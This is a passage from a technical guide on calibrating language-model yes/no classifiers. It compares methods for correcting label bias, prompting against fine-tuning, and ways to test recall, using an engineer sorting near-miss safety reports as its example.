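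The evidence is strongest that the answer words affect the model's preference, because researchers can change them while keeping the model and inputs the same. Adding passages to the prompt provides similar evidence that missing knowledge plays a role, at least for factual questions. Engineers can rarely test the effect of tuning on a commercial model, so they should check the other causes first.

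| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| "No" wins for both opposite questions, even with "N/A" in place of the report | Preference for the word "no", or for the last option if reversing the order changes the answer |
| The lean disappears with other label words in the same positions | Preference for "yes" or "no" as a word |
| The model agrees with both opposite questions when letters replace "yes" and "no" | Preference for agreeing |
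| "Yes" and "no" together have a low probability, and synonyms have much of the rest | Probability split among wordings, or a script that counts too few tokens |
| Random words from the reports pull toward one class much more than "N/A" does | Vocabulary of the subject area |
| Near misses change from "no" to "yes" when the prompt supplies a definition or a missing fact | Missing knowledge |
| Many "no" answers to near misses become "cannot tell", but few "no" answers to other reports do | Missing knowledge |
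| The lean weakens when the prompt no longer prints the word "no" | Attention to the printed option |
| The tuned model has a large offset, but its base version does not with the same prompt | Instruction tuning or a later training stage |
| Both versions have a similar offset | Pretraining, the prompt or the reports |

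## Correcting the preference without retraining

An engineer who has traced the thousand "no"s to a preference for one answer can correct for it without retraining the model. If near misses still tend to score higher than other reports, changing the score at which a report counts as a "yes" is enough. This is *calibration*, which here means shifting the label scores to remove the label prior. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) compares it to zeroing a weighing scale. In statistics, the word usually means making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right.

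### One rule with different cut-offs

Let L(x) be the log-odds of "yes" for report x. Guo and Yuan show that the common corrections for two labels all apply the same rule:

answer "yes" if L(x) > c

They differ only in how they choose c. Without a correction, c is zero.

In the earlier ten-score example, the near misses scored 5.1, 4.6, 4.4, 3.9 and 3.0, and the other reports scored 3.6, 3.1, 2.8, 2.4 and 1.6, so every answer was "yes". Subtracting the mean of 3.45 leaves five scores above zero, which belong to four near misses and, incorrectly, the report at 3.6. The other five answers become "no", which is correct for all but the near miss at 3.0. Accuracy, precision and recall are all 0.8. An answer now counts as "yes" only if the model gives "yes" more than about 97% of the probability that the two words share.

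### Cut-offs from inputs without content

*Contextual calibration*, the method of *Calibrate Before Use*, replaces the report with a text that says nothing and uses the resulting log-odds as the cut-off:

c = ln [ P("yes" | empty text) / P("no" | empty text) ]

The paper averages the probabilities over three such texts: "N/A", a mask placeholder and the empty string. In one film-review prompt with two solved examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, so the cut-off is ln(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48. The original formula divides each label's probability by its average over the three texts, which leads to the same decisions when there are two labels.

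The method needs a few extra queries and access to token probabilities. In zero-shot tests on the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on sorting news into four topics and from 71.6% to 75.8% on film reviews, but accuracy stayed at 57.8% on RTE, the two-way inference task.

Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased model would be undecided about "N/A", and that the preference a model shows there is the same as on real texts. The first assumption fails for the near-miss question, because "no" is a correct answer for "N/A". It can also fail in the other direction, toward "yes", when a task has two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both texts are "N/A", they match, and the model leans toward saying that the sentence answers the question. With one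 solved example per class in the prompt, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%.

*Pointwise mutual information* scoring removes the report altogether instead of replacing it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, score each answer by how much more probable the full prompt makes it than a short ending does:

score(answer) = ln [ P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | short ending) ]

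For a yes/no question, choosing the answer with the higher score is the same as setting c to the log-odds after the short ending, which might be just "Answer:". This takes one extra query and assumes that the ending alone shows how probable each word would be in this kind of task regardless of what the report says.

Holtzman and colleagues designed the correction to offset competition between synonyms. Across four sizes of GPT-3, it raised accuracy on film reviews by 8 to 26 points, but on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the change ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 1.5. Always giving the more common answer on BoolQ would score 62.2%. Only the largest model beat that score, and it did so with or without the correction.

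*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the task's own texts, so that the reference also includes any pull from the subject's vocabulary:

c = ln [ average P("yes" | random text) / average P("no" | random text) ]

The engineer would pool the words from all the reports, randomly draw as many as an average report contains, and put them in the prompt in place of the report. The engineer would repeat this about 20 times, with a new draw each time. The method needs unlabelled reports as well as the extra queries. It depends on the assumption that shuffled words still influence the model's answer as vocabulary but no longer describe an event.

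### The average over real reports

*Batch calibration* does without artificial inputs. Zhou and colleagues use the model's average score on the texts it has to classify:

c = [ L(x₁) + L(x₂) + … + L(x_N) ] / N

This is the correction applied to the ten scores above. It needs only a batch of inputs, without labels or extra queries. If reports arrive a few at a time, the engineer can update a running average. In tests with one example per class in the prompt, about ten unlabelled texts were enough for a good estimate.

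Anyone who implements the method has to decide what to average. Zhou and colleagues treat dividing by the average probability as equivalent to subtracting the average log-probability, but the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Their implementation notes describe a correction to log-probabilities, and Guo and Yuan average the log-odds. For the ten scores, the average log-odds is 3.45, while the average probability of "yes" is 95.3%, or a log-odds of 3.00. With a cut-off of 3.00 instead of 3.45, six reports get a "yes", only four of them near misses, and accuracy drops from 0.8 to 0.7.

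The difference arises because large gaps in log-odds become small gaps in probability near 100%. A score of 5.1 is far above 3.0 in log-odds but only four percentage points above it in probability, so the high scores hardly raise the average probability. When all the scores are on the same side of zero, averaging probabilities gives a smaller correction than averaging the scores themselves. Contextual calibration has the same ambiguity, since the original paper averages probabilities and Zhou and colleagues' version averages log-probabilities.

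Batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy on 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% when the prompt contained one example per class. Without examples, the average rose only from 63.0% to 64.1%, and contextual calibration and random words both lowered it to about 59%. Zero-shot accuracy with batch calibration rose by 9 points on RTE but fell by 18 on CB, a three-way task with only 56 items. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, a scoring method that ignored the text got 8.9% of CB right, which suggests that one of the three answers is correct for just five items. A correction that evens out how often each label is used could easily overuse that answer, but Zhou and colleagues do not test whether this caused the loss.

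### What centring does when positives are rare

Suppose only one of ten reports is a near miss. It scores 5.1, and the other nine score 3.6, 3.3, 3.1, 2.8, 2.7, 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.6. The ranking is perfect, since any cut-off between 3.6 and 5.1 would classify all ten correctly. But a cut-off at the mean, 2.88, classifies four reports as near misses. Precision is therefore 0.25, and accuracy is 0.7, which is worse than the 0.9 that always answering "no" would score.

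The mean is pulled toward whichever class is more common:

mean = 0.1 × 5.1 + 0.9 × 2.63 = 2.88

Here 2.63 is the average score of the nine other reports. Because there are so few near misses, the overall mean is close to the middle of the other reports' scores, and nearly half of those reports score above it. Unless the scores are very lopsided, subtracting the mean pushes the yes rate toward one half, whatever the true share of near misses. This is harmless on a balanced benchmark, but in a collection of a thousand reports where 10% are near misses, a model that had answered "no" every time would now give hundreds of false alarms.

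If the engineer knows the prevalence, they can rank the reports by score and answer "yes" to the top 10%. In this example that is one report, the near miss at 5.1. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends this method to any number of classes. It finds the assignment of labels that best fits the model's probabilities while using each label a fixed number of times. With two labels, changing a report from "no" to "yes" improves the fit by exactly L(x), so the best assignment gives "yes" to the highest scores. The paper's smallest example has two items, to which a model gives class 1 probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Without this constraint, the model puts both in class 2. If each class must be used once, the first item goes to class 1, which is correct. The paper's text experiments used BERT, an older model that is not instruction-tuned.

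Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, match the prevalence p in a different way. They shift the scores until the average probability of "yes", rather than the number of "yes" answers, equals p:

average of σ(L(x) − c) = p

Here σ is the logistic function. They tested this on the large version of Flan-T5 without examples, using six prompts per task and many choices of label words, and assumed the classes were equally common.

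| Method | Film reviews | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8% | 65.4% |
| Empty input | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Matching the average probability | 90.9% | 79.1% |
| Best cut-off, found with labels | 91.2% | 82.3% |

These zero-shot gains are large, but Liusie and colleagues point out that Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model, had been tuned on similar tasks, so the results may not apply where the model's ability is less certain. Matching the average probability also fails in the example with one near miss. For the ten probabilities to average 10%, the cut-off has to be about 5.45, which is above every score, so the model would answer "no" ten times. This happens because the nine other reports each have a small probability of "yes", and these add up to more than half of the total. Fixing the number of "yes" answers avoids this problem.

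A wrong prevalence leads to wrong answers, and the engineer rarely knows the true figure. It can be estimated by reading a random sample of reports. If 30 out of 300 are near misses, the estimate is 10%, with a margin of about 3 points either way. Some methods try to avoid that reading. *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues, 2023) adapts the class proportions using only a few unlabelled queries from the task, and reports better results than without the adaptation.

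### A cut-off from labelled reports

Once the engineer has read and labelled some reports, they can set the cut-off by sorting those reports by score, trying a cut-off between each pair of neighbours, and keeping the one that does best on the chosen measure. *Calibrate Before Use* gives an example in which GPT-3 called too many film reviews positive, and requiring a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5 brought accuracy to 94%. The labelled reports need to resemble the rest of the collection. The measure also has to suit the purpose, because the cut-off with the best accuracy on a balanced sample will produce many false alarms where near misses are rare.

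With a small sample, a steadier choice is to average each class separately and take the midpoint:

c = (average L of near misses + average L of other reports) / 2

Averaging within each class stops the more common class from dominating. For the ten scores with one near miss, the midpoint is (5.1 + 2.63)/2, or 3.87, and all ten answers are then correct. Bhatt and Ivanova do the equivalent by subtracting each label's average log-probability on a class-balanced set of labelled questions. They tried sets of 20 to 1,000 questions, and using more than 100 added little. On their four yes/no datasets, accuracy rose by 7 to 29 points for the untuned Llama 3.1 8B but by at most 6 for the tuned version, which had less of a preference to correct.

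They also tested whether a correction measured in one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. The success rate was only 10% for transfers to another prompt, 10% to another model in the same family, and 22% to another dataset. The engineer therefore has to measure the cut-off again after rewording the question or after the provider updates the model.

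Invented scores for the full collection show how much the choice of cut-off matters. Scores for the 100 near misses follow a bell curve centred on −2.1, and scores for the 900 other reports follow one centred on −3.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over all reports is −3.0, as before, and the AUROC is 0.92. The values for "N/A" and random words come from the engineer's earlier measurements.

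| Source of the cut-off | Cut-off | "Yes" answers | Near misses among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Random words | −3.6 | 857 | 100 | 0.12 |
| Average over all reports | −3.0 | 475 | 96 | 0.20 |
| Midpoint of the two class averages | −2.6 | 227 | 84 | 0.37 |
| "N/A" | −2.4 | 146 | 73 | 0.50 |
| Known prevalence of 10% | −2.24 | 100 | 61 | 0.61 |

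Every row uses the same ranking, so raising precision always means catching fewer near misses. "N/A" does well only because its score happens to fall between the two groups. If missing a near miss is much worse than raising a false alarm, the engineer may prefer the midpoint to the known prevalence, even though the midpoint flags more than twice as many reports.

The labelled cut-off is also imprecise. With 30 reports of each kind, the midpoint has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the number of false alarms could range from 93 to 207. Similarly, if the engineer overestimated the prevalence at 20%, the model would flag 200 reports, including 81 near misses.

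### Guo and Yuan's comparison on collapsed models

Guo and Yuan provide the most direct evidence on label collapse. They applied the corrections to 86 combinations of model and label words, with eight examples in each prompt. The model had collapsed in 45 of these combinations. Contextual calibration and random words each repaired 16 of the 45, and mutual information scoring repaired 4. Batch calibration rebalanced the yes rate in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36.

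Contextual calibration estimates the preference from empty texts, so it failed when much of the preference appeared only on real queries. For the 38 most severe collapses, Guo and Yuan divided the log-odds on empty texts by the average log-odds on real queries. When this ratio was below 0.55, the correction worked in none of the 18 cases. When it was 0.8 or more, the correction worked in four cases out of five. With "circle" and "square" as labels, the ratio was 0.95 for Llama-3, and the correction lowered the share of "circle" answers from 100% to 49%. For iLLaDA the ratio was 0.61, and the model still answered "circle" every time after the correction.

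The poor result for mutual information is weak evidence about Holtzman and colleagues' formula, because Guo and Yuan used a different reference. Their reference was the score from a prompt that kept the query but removed the examples. It therefore changed from query to query, and subtracting it could remove part of the signal along with the preference. A zero-shot prompt has no examples to remove, so the reference would equal the score itself and every corrected score would be zero.

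Batch calibration subtracts the mean log-odds, which tends to bring the yes rate close to one half whether or not the scores are informative. That was the right target here because the test sets contained equal numbers of each class. The 45 rebalanced conditions show only that a single shared offset was enough to account for the one-sided answers. Accuracy shows whether the scores also distinguished between queries. In the 36 conditions where accuracy recovered, the scores had distinguished between them all along. In the other nine, the centred log-odds contained no information about the query, so calibration replaced one constant answer with a more or less random mix of yes and no.

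A later test in the same paper, with three new pairs of label words, gave similar results. Batch calibration rebalanced all 298 collapsed conditions but brought accuracy to 70% or more in only 207. When the models sorted news into four topics, batch calibration repaired 92% of 894 collapsed conditions, compared with 5% for contextual calibration. All these tests used small models, and almost all included examples in the prompt, so the proportions may differ for a large model with a zero-shot question.

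### The 2024 survey of label bias

Before this comparison, the broadest study of such corrections was *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024). Reif and Schwartz tested five models of 7 to 40 billion weights, each in an untuned and an instruction-tuned version, on 279 tasks with fixed sets of answers. They measured the bias itself, whereas earlier work had mostly judged a correction by whether accuracy rose. One of their measures divides the spread of a model's accuracies on the different classes by its overall accuracy. On a balanced two-way task, it is 0 if the model does equally well on both classes and 1 if the model always gives the same answer.

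With two examples or none in the prompt, the measure was at least 0.6 for all models and around 0.9 for the untuned ones. Instruction tuning lowered it but did not remove the bias, and with eight examples the measure was still about 0.4. Tuning also often moved the average label probabilities further from an even split, which was a second measure. The tuned models were evidently more accurate across classes but also more confident in the labels they favoured.

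The corrections available then did not solve the problem. Contextual calibration hardly improved performance and made the bias of tuned models substantially worse. Calibrating with random words helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed on tuned models with eight or more examples. Reif and Schwartz suspected that strings such as "N/A" and jumbled words are unlike anything a model sees during instruction tuning, so its outputs for them poorly predict its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

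Their own method, *leave-one-out calibration*, uses the solved examples already in the prompt. It removes one example, asks the model to label it with the help of the rest, and repeats this for each example. It then averages the probabilities within each class before averaging across classes:

reference P("yes") = ½ × (average P("yes") on "yes" examples + average P("yes") on "no" examples)

The correction compares the model's probabilities on new inputs with this reference. With 8 or 16 examples, it beat both earlier corrections by a wide margin, although considerable bias remained. It doesn't work with a zero-shot prompt, which has no examples to leave out. Bhatt and Ivanova's later correction also averages over balanced classes but takes the labelled items from outside the prompt, so the engineer can use it with a zero-shot prompt.

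### Longer labels and models that reason first

If the engineer asks for "near miss" or "other" instead of "yes" or "no", scoring whole labels puts the longer one at a disadvantage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, show that the usual remedy, averaging over the tokens, overcorrects when the later tokens are easy to predict. Their method applies both steps to the whole label:

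score(label) = P(label | report)^(1/n) / P(label | empty text)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the label. Suppose that for the light bulb a model gives "near" a probability of 0.10, "miss" after "near" 0.95, and "other" 0.25. Averaging over the tokens gives "near miss" √(0.10 × 0.95), or 0.31, so it wrongly beats "other". If the averaged values for the empty text are 0.38 for "near miss" and 0.20 for "other", dividing by them gives final scores of 0.82 and 1.25, and "other" wins.

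With five examples in the prompt, this method beat the next best one by an average of 7 to 9 points of macro-F1 across eight datasets, most of which had many long labels. Contextual calibration without the adjustment for length scored close to zero on several of them because it overcompensated for the long labels. But on the two datasets with four or five simple classes, the uncorrected probabilities did better than this method. Guo and Yuan tried this method on two-way tasks, and it repaired none of 15 collapsed conditions. Unequal label length is evidently a separate problem from the preference that caused those collapses.

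Models that reason before answering are harder to correct. The reasoning has usually determined the answer already, so the log-odds can be far from zero in either direction and a shift of 3 may change nothing. Reasoning does not reliably remove the preference either. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured a model's initial belief by the probabilities of its direct answers. They found that this belief skewed both the reasoning the model wrote and how it used that reasoning to choose an answer.

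*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for four small models choosing between two options. The table gives the paper's estimates of each model's preference for one position over the other, where 0 means no preference.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
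| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

The preference grew in all four, and in Qwen3 it also changed direction. These estimates concern economic choices and the position of an option, not the word "no". The Claude models' smaller biases after reasoning suggest that larger models may behave differently.

The calibration experiments described here all scored immediate answers, though Bhatt and Ivanova name reasoning traces as a possible extension of their method. For a model that reasons before answering, the engineer can still rank the reports and flag the top 10%, but by a different score, such as a rating from 0 to 100 or the share of "yes" answers over repeated runs. This requires no token probabilities.

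### What a shift of scores cannot do

Subtracting a constant leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can produce only the balances between recall and false alarms that the ranking allows. In the second set of ten scores from the earlier example, the near misses scored 5.1, 3.9, 3.6, 2.8 and 2.4, and the other reports scored 4.6, 4.4, 3.1, 3.0 and 1.6. Subtracting 3.45 again produces exactly five "yes" answers, but only six of the ten answers are right, and no other cut-off does better.

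The yes rate after correction is 50% for both sets of scores, so the engineer can't use it to tell which set they have. A model without a signal may be more misleading after correction, since a mixture of "yes" and "no" looks more plausible than a thousand identical answers. The engineer should therefore measure recall and specificity after the correction, on labelled reports that weren't used to choose the cut-off.

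## Deciding between a prompt, a few hundred labels and fine-tuning

After testing for collapse and correcting the cut-off, the engineer can use labelled reports to count how many near misses the model finds and how many false alarms it raises. If those numbers are good enough, the engineer can keep the prompt. If not, more labelled reports can help improve the questions or train a classifier.

### Published classifiers replaced by a prompt

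In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 24 papers from language-processing conferences and replaced each paper's model with Jev, a commercial *typed decision model*. Such a model takes an input, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They wrote the questions from each paper's own label definitions, gave Jev no examples, and kept the paper's scoring and, where they could, its test data. They counted Jev as matching the paper's method if it scored higher or at most 0.5 points lower.

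| Test sets | Jev matched the paper's method |
|---|---|
| All | 12 of 46 |
| Two labels | 5 of 6 |
| More than 300 possible labels | 0 of 5 |
| Paper's method had trained on the paper's labels | 4 of 38 |
| Paper's method had not | 8 of 8 |

Šuppa and Kopčan chose the papers by hand, including 15 they expected to be hard cases, so 12 of 46 is not a general success rate for classification.

The result for two labels is less encouraging for a near-miss question than it looks. All five matches concerned whether a statement or summary was factual, four came from one paper, and none of the competing methods had trained on the task's labels. Four of the five scores were AUROCs, which ignore the cut-off, and for the fifth the researchers fitted the cut-off on development data. A model that answered "yes" to everything at the default cut-off could therefore have achieved all five matches if its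 scores ranked the items well.

The sixth set, LifeTox, is more like the engineer's task. It contains replies to people asking for advice on Reddit, and the model must decide whether each reply is safe or unsafe. One reply labelled "unsafe" suggests copying and pasting a newspaper article to get around a subscription. Jev's macro-F1 was 78.4, against 96.5 for a model trained on the paper's labels.

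### Rules that a label's name leaves out

Jev fell short on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan assigned a main cause to each. For 18 it was an *annotation convention*, a rule the data's labellers followed that isn't stated in the label's name. Four had very large or opaque label sets, one needed finer probabilities than Jev returns, and 11 had other or unclear causes.

The main example comes from 900 social media posts with six labels, one of which is "Incitement to Violence". The annotators used it for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the name literally and chose it for 85 posts, while the annotators chose it for 150, so Jev missed at least 65.

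A company could easily have a rule like this. Perhaps the safety officer counts every broken lifting strap as a near miss, even if nobody was in the building, because a regulator once asked for those reports. An engineer who didn't know this would see the model miss these cases and might conclude that it can't recognise near misses.

Residual categories are an extreme case, because their meaning depends on what the annotators left out of the other categories. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) tested models on 2,000 events from the Global Terrorism Database, which has nine attack types, including "Unknown". The table gives F1 for two of these types.

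| Model | Bombing or explosion | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Confli-mBERT, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| ConfliBERT, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.65 |

About 11% of events in the full test set are "Unknown", so giving every event that label would score about 0.2 for it. The prompted models scored lower than that, yet they recognised bombings nearly as well as the fine-tuned classifiers did.

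Meher describes the prompts as zero-shot, but the published prompt has five worked examples, none labelled "Unknown". It also tells the models to use that category for vague descriptions. The examples may have made the models less likely to choose it, so a missing rule doesn't entirely explain the low scores. Meher also compares the models with Confli-mBERT, which learned from a large training set of about 170,000 labelled events.

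#### Testing the explanation

The evidence that conventions caused Jev's 18 shortfalls is suggestive but not strong. A language model drafted the causes and one author checked them. They recorded high confidence for only five of the 18. One reason for attributing a shortfall to a convention was that accuracy recovered when a better question stated the convention, so the list of causes partly depends on the results it is meant to explain.

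Šuppa and Kopčan also tested this directly by taking 65 sentences from improved versions of the questions, each stating a convention, and adding them to the original questions. After calibration, this raised the score by 2.5 points on average (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4), compared with 14.4 points for the complete improved questions. Deleting the same sentences from the improved questions lowered the score by only 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

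The effect varied widely between datasets. On tweets about controversial topics, adding the sentences improved results by more than 9 points in two of three versions. On the posts with the "Incitement to Violence" label, one version lost 0.8 points and the other gained 2.5, and neither change was significant. One or two sentences may not convey what annotators learn from many cases, or something else may have caused much of the shortfall. Writing down a missing rule takes little effort, so it is worth trying, but it may not help much.

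### How far a definition changes the answers

Mohammadi and colleagues found that a definition in the prompt competes with the meaning a model has already learned for the label. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five collections of online messages, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. Adding the right definition to the prompt raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

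They also tracked the errors that models made when the prompt contained only the name of the task. Changing the prompt corrected 34.8% of these errors. It corrected 20.8% of those made with a stated confidence above 90% and 51.8% of those made with a stated confidence between 60% and 70%. Large models were not consistently easier to correct than small ones.

The definitions did affect the models' answers, however. Narrow definitions borrowed from other datasets lowered the yes rate by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest raised it by 13. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so the engineer can't use it to tell whether the model is applying the right definition. One borrowed definition gave slightly higher accuracy than the correct ones. Casanova and colleagues suggest that the annotators' labels may sometimes fit another definition better than the official one.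 If so, following the official definition could not correct some of the "errors".

One of their measures can help in choosing a model. They asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, then compared the explanation with the dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset (a correlation of 0.41 after removing differences between datasets). The engineer could ask several models what a near miss is and check which ones mention how close people were. This takes a few minutes and needs no labels, but the correlation is too modest for it to replace a test on real reports.

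The engineer can also delete the manual's definition from the prompt and see whether the answers change. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) did this with an open decision model on three familiar tasks, and accuracy stayed at about 85%, so the option names alone were enough. The definition matters more when it contains a rule the names can't convey, such as escalating a support ticket only if a customer on a certain plan wants a refund. On tickets like these, replacing the names "escalate" and "hold" with "A" and "B" raised accuracy from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 72% to 88% for Mistral-7B.

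The same change made Llama 3.1 8B give one answer for 98.6% of the tickets, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 51%. Neutral names are worth testing, but the engineer has to check the yes rate again after the change. A model can also respond to the words "yes" and "no" instead of the definitions attached to them. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions of the two options. Jev then chose a different definition for 32.5% of questions when the options were named "yes" and "no", but for only about 2% when they were named "0" and "1".

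### What a few hundred labels add

Šuppa and Kopčan then gave each method 500 labelled training examples on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short. They measured the share of the gap that each method closed:

share closed = (new score − score with the prompt alone) / (paper's score − score with the prompt alone)

On LifeTox, for example, improved questions brought Jev to 93.1, which closed (93.1 − 78.4) / (96.5 − 78.4), or 81%, of the gap.

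| Method | Median share closed, 13 tasks | LifeTox score |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with a prompt alone | 0% | 78.4 |
| Jev with calibration | 23% | 82.6 |
| Jev with optimised questions | 72% | 93.1 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 94.4 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 96.4 |
| Paper's method | 100% | 96.5 |

To improve the questions, a language model proposes new ones and Jev answers them for 400 of the labelled examples. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, then learns how to combine Jev's probabilities into a label. The language model is given the best questions and the worst mistakes and proposes 20 more versions, and this repeats for four rounds. For near misses, the final questions might be whether anything fell or moved unexpectedly, whether anyone was close enough to be hurt, and whether anyone was hurt. The regression would learn how much weight to give each answer from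 the safety officer's labels.

A search for an optimised question cost a median of $1.66 and took 11 minutes. Training an encoder, a small model that assigns a text to a class without generating words, took about 20 minutes on a graphics processor. Except on one task where training was unstable, the encoders did about as well as the optimised questions. Training a small set of added weights for Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, took about an hour on a data-centre processor. This was the most accurate of these options, though the researchers ran it only once per task.

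The figure of 500 leaves out the labels used to choose between versions, which bring the total for each search to between 876 and 1,500. When the researchers kept the finished questions and refitted the regression on only 100 labels, it closed 61% of the gap, compared with 75% for the same run with 400. But the search had already used all the labels to find those questions, so this doesn't show that 100 labels would have been enough.

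#### Labelled examples in the prompt

A simpler option is to put a few labelled reports in the prompt. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* compared ways of choosing them. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, showing Mistral-7B the 20 labelled examples most similar to each new report raised its F1 from 0.55 to 0.77. Randomly chosen examples made results worse in every comparison.

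On the two tasks with large gains, giving each text the most common label among its nearest examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement without a language model. The engineer should try this first, since it costs almost nothing to run. However, only 10% of the reports are near misses, so most of the nearest examples will be routine reports, which could push the answers back toward "no". Some of Šuppa and Kopčan's optimised questions also included similar examples, balanced across the labels.

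#### Two risks of fine-tuning

A fine-tuned classifier can also miss most examples of a rare class. In Meher's sample, Confli-mBERT found none of the sieges with hostages (an F1 of zero), although its training data contained 948. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.38 without that training. The sample had only about a dozen such events, but on the full test set Confli-mBERT found only 36 of 233. An engineer with 50 near misses to train on should check the trained classifier's yes rate as carefully as the prompted model's.

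The other risk is that a trained classifier keeps applying the old rule after the company changes it. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* fine-tuned two small models on three datasets and then attached each definition to a different label. The share of answers that kept the original meaning rose by 5 to 29 percentage points after training, while the share that followed the new definitions hardly rose. Swapping whole definitions is a bigger change than reducing two metres to one, but the engineer should expect to relabel reports and retrain when the manual changes.

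### An unfamiliar task or an unstated rule

If a model fails on the near-miss question because it can't work out from a report what could have happened, the task may be too unlike its tuning mixture. But the model may work that out well and still count different events as near misses than the safety officer does. A broader mixture would not fix this, because the rule about lifting straps exists only in one company's practice. FLAN's uneven scores on held-out tasks also show that a task's absence from the mixture doesn't predict failure.

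The search over questions suggests that the second explanation is often at least partly right. Combining Jev's answers to better questions closed most of the gap without changing its weights. On the seven tasks whose questions included no labelled examples, the median share of the gap closed was still 57%. Jev's answers must therefore have contained much of the information needed to separate the classes. The labels helped the search find useful questions and helped fit the regression to the annotators' boundary between yes and no.

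That inference doesn't apply to every failure. The 13 tasks had at most 40 labels each, and the researchers included eight of them because they had already attributed a large gap to conventions.

The missed reports can help the engineer tell which explanation applies. If most of them involve broken straps with nobody nearby, the prompt probably lacks a rule. If they have nothing in common and a colleague can easily recognise them using only the manual, a stronger model or a trained classifier is more likely to help.

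### A procedure for the near-miss reports

The engineer should first ask how many more reports will arrive. If the 1,000 reports are the whole job, one person can read them all in about 17 hours at a minute each, so labelling half of them to train a classifier has little point. The steps below assume the company will keep receiving thousands of reports.

1. **Label 300 random reports.** About 30 will be near misses. Two people should label the first 100 separately and discuss every report that only one of them called a near miss. These discussions are likely to bring out unstated rules, which go into the prompt.
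2. **Use those 300 reports to develop the classifier.** The engineer compares wordings, label words and models, measures the AUROC and sets a cut-off.
3. **Set the requirements before the final test.** Suppose the safety officer wants at least 80% of near misses found and is willing to have people read up to a quarter of all reports.
4. **Test the fixed prompt and cut-off on new random reports.**

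A low AUROC in the second step can be reason enough to stop the project. With 30 near misses and 270 other reports, a model that can't tell the two apart would usually score between 0.39 and 0.61. Even an AUROC of 0.8 may be too low. If the scores are bell-shaped, as assumed earlier, finding 80% of near misses would mean flagging about 41% of all reports, compared with about 19% at an AUROC of 0.92.

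#### Recall measured on 20 near misses

A fresh sample of 200 reports will contain only about 20 near misses, and the precision of the recall estimate depends on those 20. If the model finds 16, its recall is 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089

or about 9 percentage points. A 95% interval that allows for the small sample runs from 58% to 92%. The model might miss two near misses in five or fewer than one in ten.

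The next table shows what the engineer can conclude about the 80% requirement. "Stop" means the whole interval is below 80%, and "go on" means the whole interval is above it.

| Near misses in the test | Reports to read | Interval if the model finds 80% | Stop | Undecided | Go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 200 | 58% to 92% | 12 or fewer found | 13 to 19 | all 20 |
| 50 | about 500 | 67% to 89% | 34 or fewer | 35 to 45 | 46 or more |
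| 100 | about 1,000 | 71% to 87% | 72 or fewer | 73 to 87 | 88 or more |

With twenty near misses, the engineer can reject a poor classifier but can approve a classifier only if it finds all twenty. Approving most usable models will take at least 50. It is best to fix the test size in advance, because adding reports until the result looks good makes the intervals too optimistic.

| Result | Decision |
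|---|---|
| The two people still disagree about many near misses after discussing them | Stop until the company settles its definition |
| AUROC is below about 0.6 with every wording | Drop this model and try a stronger one, or train a classifier |
| Recall and the number of flagged reports both meet the requirements | Keep the prompt |
| The missed near misses share a rule that the prompt doesn't state | Add the rule and test on new reports |
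| The scores rank reports fairly well, but the misses have no clear pattern | Label about 1,000 reports, then optimise the questions or fine-tune |
| A model trained on those labels also fails | Leave the decision to people, and use the scores at most to set the reading order |

For the fifth result, fine-tuning an open language model is better if accuracy matters most and someone can run the training. Optimised questions suit a team without its own hardware, but the model must return probabilities.

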